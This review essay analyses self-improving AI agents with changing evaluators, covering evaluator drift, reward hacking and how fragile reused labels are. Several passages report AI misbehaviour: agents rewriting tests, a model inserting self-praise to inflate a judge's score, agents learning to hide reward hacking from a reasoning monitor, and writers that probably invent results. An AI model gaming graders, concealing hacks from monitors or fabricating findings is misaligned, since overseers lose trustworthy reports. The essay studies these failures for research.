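In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score. It starts with one coding agent that edits its own code. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of versions as starting points for more edits. The language models inside the agents stay frozen, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026)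 notes.

An agent's own score may be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an agent together with all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 8 and 9, the family's success rate is 21/30, or 0.70, so the search keeps editing this family despite the parent's 0.40. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended self-editing beyond coding and let agents edit the procedure that proposes the edits.

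All these systems keep one evaluator for a whole run. So does RQGM's main baseline, HGM-H, which combines the Huxley search with the editable agents of *Hyperagents*.

### How one evaluator replaces another

Each entry in RQGM's archive is a workspace with several roles, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, plus a meta-agent that edits their shared code. At each step, the search either has the meta-agent create a new workspace from a promising one, or tests an existing workspace on one task and records whether it passed.

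The search runs in epochs. Throughout an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges every writer's papers. Meanwhile, each new workspace contains its own version of the reviewer, called a challenger, which the search tests on papers with known accept or reject decisions.

At the end of the epoch, the search calculates a cautious estimate of each candidate's accuracy, a value that the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. A reviewer that got 9 of 10 papers right has an estimate of 0.636, and one that got 80 of 100 right has 0.725. The candidate with the highest estimate wins, and the incumbent keeps its place in a tie.

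Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe this in their blog post, *who evaluates the evaluator*, as promoting a challenger only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better. The rule is weaker than that, because it never tests the difference between two candidates. A challenger that got 158 of 200 papers right has an estimate of 0.738, so it would replace the incumbent that got 80 of 100 right, even though the challenger's observed accuracy is slightly lower.

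When a challenger wins, the search freezes it as the evaluator for the next epoch and erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, but keeps results from fixed tests and labels. The search can also keep the papers already written and have the new reviewer read them, which saves writing new ones.

Rescoring takes computation, so the search can replace an evaluator only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, up to 8,192 in a run of 12,288. Even if it did so every time, it would erase at most 16,383 scores in total. If it could replace an evaluator after every evaluation, the limit would be about 75 million.

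### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 8 of writer A's 10 papers. A stricter reviewer then takes over and accepts 5 of 10 papers from a new writer, B. If the search keeps the old scores, A leads by 0.8 to 0.5, but the two scores come from different reviewers. The stricter reviewer then reads ten of A's papers and accepts 3. Adding these to the old results gives A 11 out of 20, or 0.55, which is still ahead of B. If the search discards the old results instead, A's score falls to 0.3 and B leads.

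Iacob and colleagues checked this by comparing rankings of the archive before and after replacing the evaluator. When the search kept the old scores, the correlation between the two rankings stayed at 0.90 or higher. When it erased them, the correlation settled well below 1 in all three domains they examined. So erasing the scores lets a new evaluator change the ranking, although the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

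### What the selection rule guarantees

Let *Q* be an evaluator's true accuracy on the labelled examples and *b* its estimated score. Suppose that no candidate's estimate is off by more than η. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so:

*Q*(new) ≥ *b*(new) − η ≥ *b*(old) − η

*b*(old) − η ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

The new evaluator's true accuracy is therefore at most 2η below the old one's. For example, if η is 0.03, an incumbent with a true accuracy of 0.80 might have an estimate of 0.77, and a challenger with a true accuracy of 0.75 might have one of 0.78. The challenger would then replace the incumbent despite being 0.05 less accurate, which is within the limit of 0.06.

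The same argument applies to every candidate, so the winner is within 2η of the best one. If earlier evaluators stay among the candidates, small losses can't add up over many replacements the way they could under EvoRS's replay test.

The guarantee is loose when there are few labels and tightens as more are added. For the reviewer with 80 of 100 right, the cautious estimate is 0.075 below the observed accuracy. If the reviewer's true accuracy were also 0.80, η would be at least 0.075, and the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.15. That limit is pessimistic, because the rule marks down candidates with similar records by similar amounts.

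The guarantee also covers only the evaluator's accuracy on the labelled examples. A reviewer could become better at judging human-written papers while becoming more lenient towards machine-written ones, and the guarantee would still hold. Every replacement depends on the same labels, so a winning evaluator may partly fit quirks in those labels. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the writer improves from one epoch to the next.

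That last gap affects how to read the results, because some roles have their own ground truth and others don't:

| Role | What scores it during the search | Are its scores comparable across epochs? |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Executable tests | Yes, on the tests |
| Code reviewer | Past decisions to accept or reject code changes | Yes |
| Paper reviewer | Conference decisions | Yes, on these decisions |
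| Proof grader | Human grades | Yes |
| Paper writer | The current frozen reviewer | Only within an epoch |
| Prover | The current frozen grader | Only within an epoch |

The search can select one best grader for a whole run, but only the best writer or prover of each epoch. The researchers then compare these epoch winners using a fixed panel of AI judges.

### Coding with a co-evolved reviewer

The October version of the preprint tests coding on DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks rewritten to prevent memorization. RQGM developed a coder and a code reviewer together. Its best coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, while HGM-H's best coder solved 75.0%.

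There were only 28 held-out tasks, so RQGM's coder solved 23 and the other solved 21. The preprint gives no interval, but by a standard calculation the 95% intervals would be about 64% to 92% and 57% to 87%. In the case most favourable to RQGM, its coder solved every task the other did plus two more. Even that would be weak evidence of a difference, because two equally good coders that differed on only two tasks would have a 50% chance of both tasks going to the same coder.

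It is also doubtful how much the reviewer contributed. Until the last replacement, the reviewers accepted nearly every patch, which tells the search very little, and the winning coder appeared after only three replacements. RQGM used 587 million tokens before it produced its winner, compared with 429 million for HGM-H. (These totals count an output token as five input tokens.)

In an earlier test on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the reviewer did seem to reduce the number of tokens the search needed. RQGM's coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks, HGM-H's solved 116, and RQGM needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to pass the baseline. Reading a patch takes one call to the model, whereas testing the coder takes a whole session of edits and tool calls.

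Ninety percent of the accepted edits in the Polyglot run changed code that both roles used. One of the most important edits kept leftover installation files out of the submitted patches. Such a fix could help a coder under almost any evaluator, so some of the gain may come from developing two roles in one workspace rather than from replacing the reviewer.

### Provers and their graders

For mathematics, RQGM developed a prover and a grader that compares proofs with a reference solution. The final comparison used 20 olympiad problems, and three graders marked each proof out of 7. RQGM had developed one of the three alongside its prover, so the table also gives the average without that grader.

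| Prover | Average, three graders | Average without RQGM's grader | Full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25, built by hand | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0 |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0 |
| RQGM's best | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3 |

RQGM's lead over the hand-built prover disappears when its own grader is excluded from the panel. Its lead over HGM-H is also uncertain, because the standard errors for the three-grader averages are about 0.4. Those standard errors assume that the 60 marks are independent, but three graders marking the same proof will often agree, so the real uncertainty is larger.

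The grader can be tested more cleanly because its grades can be compared with human ones. In the main run, it had the best accuracy on 100 held-out items, and the search reached it with a third of the tokens HGM-H needed. A separate experiment with a smaller model and a budget of 1,024 evaluations tested what each mechanism contributed. With all the mechanisms on, the best grader matched the human grade on 67.3% of 548 items (95% interval 57.6% to 76.9%). Without replacements it matched 56.0% (44.7% to 67.2%), and a control based on the Huxley search matched 65.7%. The intervals are wide because the items come from only 20 problems.

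Matching the labels better can make an evaluator stricter or more lenient, depending on its earlier mistakes. Iacob and colleagues describe the evaluation as getting harder while the agents get better, but the grader's largest improvement came from an edit that made it more lenient by telling it to stop marking down terse proofs. The Polyglot code reviewer also acquired a rule to accept a patch when the evidence was balanced.

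### Paper writing

The writer receives the title and abstract of a real paper and writes a full paper. Each of the three writers below produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged all of them. The last row gives the same reviewers' verdicts on 100 human-written papers from a separate test.

| Accepted papers (%) | Sakana | DGM-H | HGM-H | RQGM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H's writer | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
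| RQGM's writer, at a similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| RQGM's best writer | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |
| Human authors | 13 | 25 | 45 | 32 | 28.8 |

The 95% margins are 4.0 points for the first average and 4.8 for the next two. As with the proofs, the calculation assumes that four verdicts on one paper are independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. They also don't cover the chance that another search would find a better or worse writer. Still, the difference is large, and it remains without the reviewer that developed alongside the winning writer, with averages of 25.7% for HGM-H's writer and 43.7% for RQGM's best.

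It is less clear that changing the evaluator produced the gain. HGM-H's writer was developed against the Sakana reviewer, a fixed prompt that matched 63 of 100 conference decisions and accepted 13 of those papers. The same reviewer accepted 1% of the writer's final papers. An evaluator that rejects almost everything gives a search little information about which papers are better, even if the evaluator never becomes outdated. There was a similar doubt about ECHO's frozen critic. A fairer control would give HGM-H a good reviewer from RQGM's search and keep that reviewer frozen.

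An experiment with a smaller model comes closer to this. In the search with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the final writer's validation papers, so it could no longer separate good writers from better ones. That reviewer matched 78.2% of the labelled decisions, while the reviewer from a run with replacements matched 91.2%. But some replacements in these runs fixed reliability problems without improving the reviewing, and the experiment has no common panel for comparing the writers.

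### A pool of papers that got through

In the main comparison, HGM-H's reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of machine-written ones. RQGM tries to correct this kind of leniency with an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the search collects the machine-written papers that it had accepted, and candidates then earn credit for rejecting them:

score = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

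A reviewer that rejects every paper scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and one that accepts every paper also scores 0.5, so a reviewer has to tell papers apart to score higher.

The pool also weakens the guarantee. The pool changes at each replacement, so the same reviewer can get a different score before and after. The limit on the loss becomes 2η + δ, where δ is the largest change the new pool makes to any reviewer's score. Because the pool counts for a quarter of the score, δ could be as large as 0.25. The guarantee applies to the combined score, so accuracy on the human papers alone can fall by more than this limit. The reviewer chosen with the pool matched 80 of 100 conference decisions, compared with 84 for the one it replaced, although a difference of four papers could easily be due to chance.

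The new reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by RQGM's two writers. Iacob and colleagues call it equally stringent on both groups. But it accepted only 10% of papers by HGM-H's writer, so the match depends on which system wrote the papers. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good. Nobody judged the papers in the pool individually, and the score counts each one as a paper to reject because a machine wrote it and the old reviewer accepted it. If the writer learned to produce good papers, the reviewer would learn from the pool to reject those too.

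### Do more acceptances mean better papers?

The panel accepted 40.5% of the papers by RQGM's best writer and 28.8% of the human-written ones. In the starting code, only the coding agent has tools, so a writer cannot run the experiments that its paper describes. Any detailed results beyond those in the abstract are probably invented. The reviewers judge the text without seeing data or code, so the higher acceptance rate does not establish that the writer outperforms researchers who submitted their work to a conference.

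The panel is also less varied than it appears, because all four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, as do all three writers. Even judges built on different models accepted many of the same wrong answers in the self-play experiments on mathematics, and language models often favour machine-written text. The reviewers do differ in strictness. They accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

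Some of the improvement may come from presentation. The edits that led to RQGM's writers included a longer word target, a way to continue a paper from where it had stopped, and a fix that recovered papers in the wrong output format. Reviewers are right to prefer a complete paper, but these edits don't improve the research. Other edits added rules against going beyond the evidence and using language that seeks acceptance, so the search wasn't simply selecting for flattery.

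The panel results are decent evidence that several differently prompted AI reviewers prefer papers by RQGM's writers to the baseline's. No human experts scored the papers, and the four reviewers' agreement with conference decisions, between 63% and 88%, comes only from papers that people wrote. A blind test could ask human reviewers to check the claims as well as the writing in the original papers and in those that RQGM's and the baseline's writers produced from the same abstracts.

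## Which components drift, and how the drift shows

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator only at set points, which makes the changes easy to notice. Changes are harder to notice when a judge's weights shift slightly at every step. The table compares how each component can fail, and the last column separates failures that researchers have measured from those supported only by argument.

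| Component | State retained | Aim of the update | Characteristic failure | Visible sign | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's weights | The judge model | Agree with labels, known outcomes or its own preferred judgements | Becomes lenient, or makes the same mistakes as the policy | Old answers get higher marks than before | Leniency measured; shared mistakes measured mainly in frozen judges |
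| Criteria | A list, or the model that writes it | Separate current answers, or score the preferred answer higher | Rewards a habit, or drops a criterion that was still needed | Rewards look healthy while outside tests stand still | Mostly argued |
| Scoring and combination | The reward program and the agent's notes | Repair one fault without causing others | Small losses add up over many revisions | One measure slips a little at each revision | Argued |
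| Credit assignment | The step scorer | Make step scores add up to the outcome | Gets the total right but credits the wrong steps | Early steps score about the same in successes and failures | Weak step scores measured; harm to the policy argued |
| Routing | Thresholds and stored training pairs | Keep exclusions and phase lengths near their targets | Some kinds of question rarely train the policy | The mix of questions in policy updates changes | Argued |
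| Acceptance rule | The chosen evaluator and its test pool | Pick the evaluator that best matches the labels | Fits the labels but misjudges new kinds of answer | Accuracy on labels holds while verdicts on new answers get worse | Argued |

None of these systems trains its acceptance rule. Iacob and colleagues (last row) keep the rule fixed, and the evaluator it selects carries over, along with any machine-written papers added to the test pool.

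Measurements of drift are scarce because most of the papers report how good the final policy was, and few score the same answers with early and late versions of the evaluator.

### Different scores for the same answer

The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* came to score the same answers more than half a point higher. GRPO cancels a rise that is equal for every answer to a question, but on a scale with a maximum, growing leniency eventually shrinks the gaps between good answers. Suppose the maximum is 5, three answers would get 3.0, 4.0 and 4.8, and the judge becomes more generous by 0.6. The scores become 3.6, 4.6 and 5.0, so the gap between the best two shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4.

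In EvoLM and RACE, which use the same weights for answers and rubrics, scores can also shift during a phase that trains only the policy. Chen and colleagues, who developed RACE, checked the rubrics on 100 fixed questions during their run with phases of fixed length:

| Training step | Rubrics in a valid format (%) | Criteria that are only short labels (%) | Questions with tied rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
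| 200 | 70 | 9 | 32 |
| 400 | 87 | 4 | 27 |
| 600 | 99 | 5 | 27 |
| 800 | 95 | 10 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 12 | 44 |

They conclude that better rubrics don't necessarily produce more informative rewards. That fits the first 600 steps, when the format improved greatly and ties hardly changed. But the rubrics then got worse on both measures, and most of the rise in ties came during this decline. Between steps 800 and 1,000, valid formatting fell by 13 points and ties rose by 15. If a badly formatted rubric tends to give every answer the same score, bad formatting could explain much of the increase in ties.

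The policy's benchmark results gave no hint of this. Its average on five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000.

### The same criterion, applied differently

A criterion can keep its wording while its effect changes. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and describe three causes.

A criterion can drift for three reasons. First, the policy's answers change. When most answers contain serious errors, a criterion for factual accuracy separates the badly wrong ones from the rest. Once most answers are nearly correct, the score on that criterion may depend on whether a minor date is right. Second, the policy learns to satisfy the criterion's wording without meeting its intention. Shan and Shao give the example of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with written principles, where too much training led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies. Third, an update to the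 judge can change how it interprets the criterion.

Only an update to the judge changes the score of a saved answer, so scoring old answers again can miss the other two causes.

There is less evidence for semantic drift than for reward hacking in general. Shan and Shao present semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature, but over-optimization as an established finding. They cite EvoLM as direct evidence of drift because its criteria changed from general requests for accuracy to specific answers such as 144. But the text of the criteria changed, so EvoLM doesn't show a fixed criterion acquiring a new meaning. Kimi K2 would be a better test because its critic keeps learning while applying human-written rubrics, but Moonshot AI's published results cover only the finished model.

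### Errors that the policy and evaluator share

If the policy and the evaluator make the same mistake, training can increase their agreement without improving the answers, as it did in the self-play experiment on mathematics.

The risk is greater when the policy is more capable than its evaluator. In one study that Wang and colleagues review, stronger models appeared well aligned on qualities a weaker supervisor could judge reliably, but did worse on those it couldn't. A research agent might produce neat citations and poor arguments if its judge could check only the citations.

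Adding a monitor doesn't necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues on coding agents, in which a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one given only its actions. But when the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, agents could learn to keep hacking without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A drop in detected hacks would then look like an improvement.

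### Misplaced credit and missing examples

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that ARCO's step scores are connected to the outcome only by a simple constraint on their sum. An update can therefore move credit from one search to another without changing the evaluator's error on the outcome.

Routing can fail by keeping some kinds of question out of the policy's training. Suppose a judge gives each answer either full marks or none, and the policy gets a hard question right one time in ten. All eight answers in a group would be wrong 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so ordinary GRPO would learn from this question on 57% of its appearances. RACE's starting threshold also excludes groups with exactly one right answer, which occur another 38% of the time, so only 19% of appearances would train the policy. A question that the policy gets right half the time would pass the threshold on 93% of its appearances.

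The policy would then get the least practice on the questions where it most needs to improve, and slow improvement would keep those questions out of later updates. This is an extreme case, because RACE's judge gives finer scores and its threshold moves during training. The total share of excluded groups could still look normal, since it doesn't show which questions are missing.

Repeatedly selecting updates can also cause drift. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish between whether an update is useful where it was tested and whether it is safe elsewhere. For example, the instruction that stopped the Red Queen Gödel Machine's grader from marking down terse proofs could become harmful if later provers began to leave out the difficult steps. The survey presents this drift as possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

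The paper also warns that a good result at one moment doesn't show that the cause of a problem is gone. DR Tulu's deletion rule carries this risk, because a habit can return after the loop has dropped the criterion against it. Testing for the habit would have to continue through later training.

### What the loop's own records can reveal

Ties show up directly in the rewards. A developer can find score shifts by saving some early answers and rescoring them with the current judge. Routing problems show up in a count of how many questions from each category trained the policy, as long as the category labels are useful.

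Misplaced credit is harder to find because checking for it means trying a different action from the same situation, which is practical in a coding sandbox but usually not in a conversation with a real customer.

Errors that the policy and the judge share are the hardest to detect from inside the loop. For example, a judge might accept 95 of 100 answers in each of two training runs. In one run all 95 are right, and in the other 40 of them are wrong in ways that neither the policy nor the judge recognizes. The two runs could also have the same rewards and written explanations, in which case no analysis of those records could tell them apart. A policy that exploits a criterion's wording poses the same problem, because the judge records each exploit as a success.

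### A collapse with another main cause

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, report a run in which training collapsed soon after a change to the evaluator, though the change was not the main cause.

The SMITH system trains one model to write small software tools and use them. Each tool has a Python function and a schema, which lists the function's name and inputs for other models. A program first checks that the function and the schema match. An evaluator, which starts as a copy of the original model, then tries to answer test questions with the tool, and the tool's reward rises with each correct answer. A separate judge, which stayed fixed in this run, grades the quality of the code.

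After step 5, the researchers synchronized the evaluator with the current policy. The reward had risen at every step until then, but it fell sharply over the next two:

| Step | Tools that failed the matching check (%) | Evaluator's average score for all tools (0 to 1) | Average for tools that passed the check (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.684 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.662 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 23.9 | 0.500 | 5.26 |
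| 7 | 28.6 | 0.332 | 3.72 |

(Tam and colleagues give the figures in the last column for steps 5 and 6. Those for steps 4 and 7 follow from the other two columns.)

A tool that failed the check never reached the evaluator and counted as zero. Among the tools that passed, the average fell only from 5.44 to 5.26. If that average had stayed at 5.44, the average for all tools at step 6 would still have fallen from 0.662 to 0.517. The failed checks account for about nine-tenths of the drop at that step.

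The comparison isn't perfect, because the old and new evaluators tested different tools, and better tools could have hidden a weaker evaluator. But the evaluator didn't change again between steps 6 and 7, when the average for tools that passed fell to about 3.7, so the tools had probably become worse by then. The average had also varied before the synchronization, though, from about 4.2 to 6.0.

Tam and colleagues trace the failed checks to what they call naming drift. The policy had begun to write code with several helper functions, and its schemas sometimes referred to a function the code didn't properly define. They attribute much of this to a mismatch in the rewards. The program treated a missing function as a complete failure, while the judge's scoring rule only halved the mark. Because the judge's mark had a weight of 0.5, a broken tool with a mark of 0.4 after halving would still earn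 0.2.

However, they also report that the system stopped processing failed tools before the judge saw them, so those tools couldn't have earned this partial credit. The logged scores support that account. The judge's average for all tools fell from 0.722 to 0.561, as expected if failed tools got zero and the rest averaged about 0.74 at both steps. Another of their explanations fits better, which is that code with helper functions had been earning high rewards, and the policy came to use them so heavily that the names stopped matching.

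Tam and colleagues recommend tracking each kind of structural failure separately. In this run, that would have helped identify the cause at step 6, but it would not have given an earlier warning, because at step 5 the share of tools with a missing function was 0.0%, its lowest value so far.

### Fixed and changing evaluators

A fixed evaluator can also become unreliable. This happened to the frozen judges in the self-play experiments and to PRIME's step scorer, which stayed accurate only when it was updated. Wang and colleagues describe a stronger form of updating, called APO, which trains the reward model and the policy as opponents so that the reward model adapts to the policy's latest answers.

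SMITH's later experiments also support updating the evaluator. The full system scored 78.3% on types of task it hadn't trained on, compared with 66.9% for a version that never synchronized its evaluator. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so a more lenient evaluator can't explain the gain. The successful system and the failed run both synchronized the evaluator, which is further evidence that synchronization alone didn't cause the collapse.

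The results on reward hacking are more mixed. In the EvoRS experiments, Li and colleagues found that all three changing reward systems led to less hacking on writing tasks than either fixed rubric. On roleplay, EvoRS had the lowest rate, but the other two changing systems had higher rates than both fixed rubrics. Updating the reward system can reduce hacking, but whether it does seems to depend on what the system changes and how it chooses the changes.

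A fixed evaluator keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. This gives the policy more time to exploit them, but a developer who finds one knows it will remain. Updating the evaluator may remove a weakness or introduce a new one, so earlier checks can stop being valid. A changing evaluator is therefore harder to audit, even when it produces a better policy.

Zong and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of fixed and changing components. They included a paper only if it tested fixed and evolving versions with the same underlying model and evaluation. If a paper had several baselines, they chose the one that differed mainly in whether the other component could change. They calculated averages and improvements within each paper, because scores from different benchmarks can't be pooled directly. Evolution improved performance in most settings, and the gains shrank as training went on.

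Because the versions are matched, this is better evidence than comparing each new system with its weakest rival. But a fixed version can perform poorly for reasons other than being fixed, as ECHO's untrained critic may have. Papers introducing an evolving system may also be less likely to be published if the system fails. And the survey covers much more than evaluators, including attackers that train against defenders and simulated worlds that get harder as an agent improves.

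The evidence that gains level off is weaker, because Zong and colleagues left out training curves that never rose above their starting point. They rescaled each remaining curve so that its largest gain equalled 1, then averaged the curves across papers. Averaging them this way can create a plateau that no single run had. Suppose one run has gains of 0, 0.5 and 1 at the start, middle and end, and another has 0, 1 and 0.4. Their average is 0, 0.75 and 0.70, which looks like levelling off, although the first run was still improving and the second had lost more than half its gain.

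Zong and colleagues suggest that systems might get past the plateau by changing the process that controls their own evolution. Their data don't test that idea. The comparison also measures how well the systems performed their tasks, so it can't show whether the evaluators stayed accurate.

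## What external anchors can and cannot limit

An external anchor holds one part of a training loop in place while the rest changes. It can supply training signal, gate which updates the loop keeps, or audit the results without influencing them. Once an anchor supplies the reward, the policy trains towards whatever passes it, so passing becomes weaker evidence of improvement and the anchor is less useful for gating or auditing. The self-play experiment on GSM8K could reveal false progress because it used the answer key only for the audit.

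| Anchor | What it holds in place | How loops use it | Drift it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests and exact answers | The verdict on an outcome | Training signal in PRIME; audit in the self-play experiment | Bad reasoning behind right answers; qualities that no test covers |
| Held-out human labels | The evaluator's measured accuracy on those examples | Gate in the Red Queen Gödel Machine; audit in the first self-rewarding loop | Misjudgement of new kinds of answer |
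| Retrieved evidence | Facts in the criteria | Training signal, through DR Tulu's rubrics | Which facts matter; sources that no search found |
| Frozen judge | How a given criterion applies to a given answer | Training signal in EvoLM and RACE | Changes in the criteria; weaknesses the policy can exploit |
| Penalty for departing from a reference model | Distance from the starting point | Part of the training signal in EvoLM | Bad habits that need only a small departure |
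| Required match with outcomes | The total credit for an attempt | Training signal for ARCO's step scorer | How the steps share the total |
| Continuing human review | Whatever the reviewers examine | Any of the three jobs | Answers nobody reviews; changes in the reviewers' own standards |

### Tests and exact answers

A program that runs tests returns the same result for the same answer throughout training. *Agentic Evolution* (2026), a survey by Microsoft's Sico Team of about 300 papers, finds that the strongest reported results for systems that improve without human involvement occur where such a verifier exists and is independent of the system. Without one, signals such as a model's own judgements bring diminishing returns and can get worse with repetition.

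Better training is only one possible reason for that pattern. Improvement is also easier to demonstrate with a reliable test, so tasks with good tests might account for more of the strong published results even if training on them worked no better.

Tests also work only while the policy can't tamper with them. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking includes agents that rewrite the tests or exploit the logs. A test covers only what it checks, so developers often combine it with a judge.

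*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) is an example of this combination. It trains a model to predict what a terminal, website or phone will show after an agent acts. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the average is multiplied by 5 for a score from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The Qwen Team combines judge and program at a ratio of 9 to 1 and calls the program an "objective anchor". During training, the model learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a note that an operation had succeeded and every field was filled in correctly.

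Suppose the ratio describes the weights within each reward:

reward = 0.9 × judge's score + 0.1 × program's score

A prediction then loses 2.5 points if it fails the program's check, but gains 4.5 if it includes praise that raises the judge's average mark from 3 to 4. If every prediction in a group fails the check, the program gives them all the same score, and the judge alone determines what the policy learns. A small share of checked reward may therefore be too weak to cancel a flaw in the judge. The Qwen Team also addressed the flaw directly by hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge and instructing the judge to mark predictable content by exact match, so praise there adds nothing to the mark.

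Access to the right answer doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. In another version, the judge saw the real output and chose which prediction was closer to it, the current policy's or the original model's. Training progressed slowly because the verdict was all or nothing and became unstable when both predictions were plausible.

### A frozen judge with changing criteria

EvoLM's frozen judge is the clearest partial anchor. Apart from random variation, its score depends only on the question, the answer and the rubric. If a saved answer's score changes, a developer can therefore attribute the change to the rubric, which would be impossible if the judge were also learning.

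But the judge doesn't keep the standard itself from changing. The same essay could score 0.6 under a rubric that asks for evidence and 0.9 under a later one that asks for a closing summary, even if the judge applied both rubrics perfectly. Similarly, ARCO requires step scores to add up to the outcome, which fixes the total credit but not each step's share.

### A penalty for departing from a reference model

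Many loops subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the policy's answers, where p is the probability the policy gives an answer and q is the probability the reference gives it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues point out that this measure treats all departures alike, whether they make the answers better or worse. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 10% of the time, and the trained policy does so 50% of the time. If nothing else changes, the divergence is:

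0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.51

Raising a policy's rate of agreement from 10% to 50% adds about 0.5 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. Harmless changes of wording that add 0.01 nats per token would add 5 over a 500-token answer, about ten times as much. With the KL penalty's weight, β, at 0.05, an evaluator that scores agreement only 0.11 higher than disagreement is enough to make 50% the policy's best rate. Wang and colleagues report that over-optimization occurs even under strict limits on KL divergence, both in ordinary reinforcement learning and in DPO.

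The penalty limits how far a bad evaluator can move the policy, whichever part of the evaluator has changed, but it also limits how much a good evaluator can improve the policy.

### Reusing one set of labels

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as making evaluation part of the improvement loop. The machine's human labels stay outside the loop, though, and largely determine which evaluator is selected. Reusing the same labels to compare many evaluators tends to make the selected one look better than it is.

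Suppose each evaluator has a true accuracy of 0.8 and the loop tests it on 200 labelled examples. The standard error of its measured accuracy is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 could easily score 0.77 or 0.83 by luck. If the loop tests 20 equally good evaluators whose errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner will score about 0.85, an apparent gain of 0.05 when nothing has improved. The table gives the average overstatement for other numbers of evaluators and labels.

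| Evaluators compared | 200 labels | 800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

Using four times as many labels halves the overstatement, while comparing 5 evaluators instead of 20 removes only about two-fifths of it. Testing the chosen evaluator on fresh labels that played no part in the choice removes the overstatement on average, although an estimate from 200 such labels would still have a standard error of 0.028. If the loop then uses those labels to choose the next evaluator, the overstatement returns.

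In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because evaluators descended from one another will often get the same examples wrong. This reduces the overstatement, and a correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves it. But a loop can also create new evaluators after seeing which examples the old ones got wrong. The new evaluators may then fit chance patterns in the labels, which could make the overstatement larger than the table shows.

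Choosing the highest scorer is still worthwhile when the evaluators differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03, about the same as the measurement error, roughly half of the winner's measured lead over the average is real, so a loop that records the whole lead as progress overstates its improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's limit on lost accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on the largest estimation error among all the candidates, which tends to grow as the search tests more of them.

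None of this helps if the labels cover the wrong kind of answer. More verdicts on human-written papers wouldn't reveal that a reviewer was too lenient towards machine-written ones. In their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues make the same point about checks in general, that passing one shows only that an update meets the requirements the check includes.

### Reviewers whose judgement can shift

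Unlike stored labels, people who keep reviewing answers can judge new kinds of answer as the policy starts to produce them. The Sico Team concludes that reliable improvement seems to depend on human involvement where no independent verifier exists. But it describes human input as rare and limited in how much information it can carry, and argues that working with AI can change human judgement.

For this second claim, *Agentic Evolution* reviews nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics. They suggest that using AI without features designed to support people's own thinking can reduce their ability to evaluate work independently. Whether this happens depends on the task and on how people interact with the AI, and users often don't notice when it does.

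Such a decline could look like progress in a training loop. Suppose 10% of answers are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. The reviewer approves 92%. If the reviewer later catches only 60% of the faulty answers, approvals rise to 94%, although the answers are no better and twice as many faulty ones get through. Mixing in answers with known faults would reveal the decline.

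These findings come from studies of thinking, learning and work, so applying them to people who supervise training is an extrapolation. The Sico Team also has a stake in the conclusion, because Microsoft presents its Sico platform as evidence that reliability comes from human operators and AI workers adapting to each other.

### A claimed trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that a group of AI agents can't have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanged safety all at once. If this is right, any loop that keeps improving needs some outside correction to stay safe.

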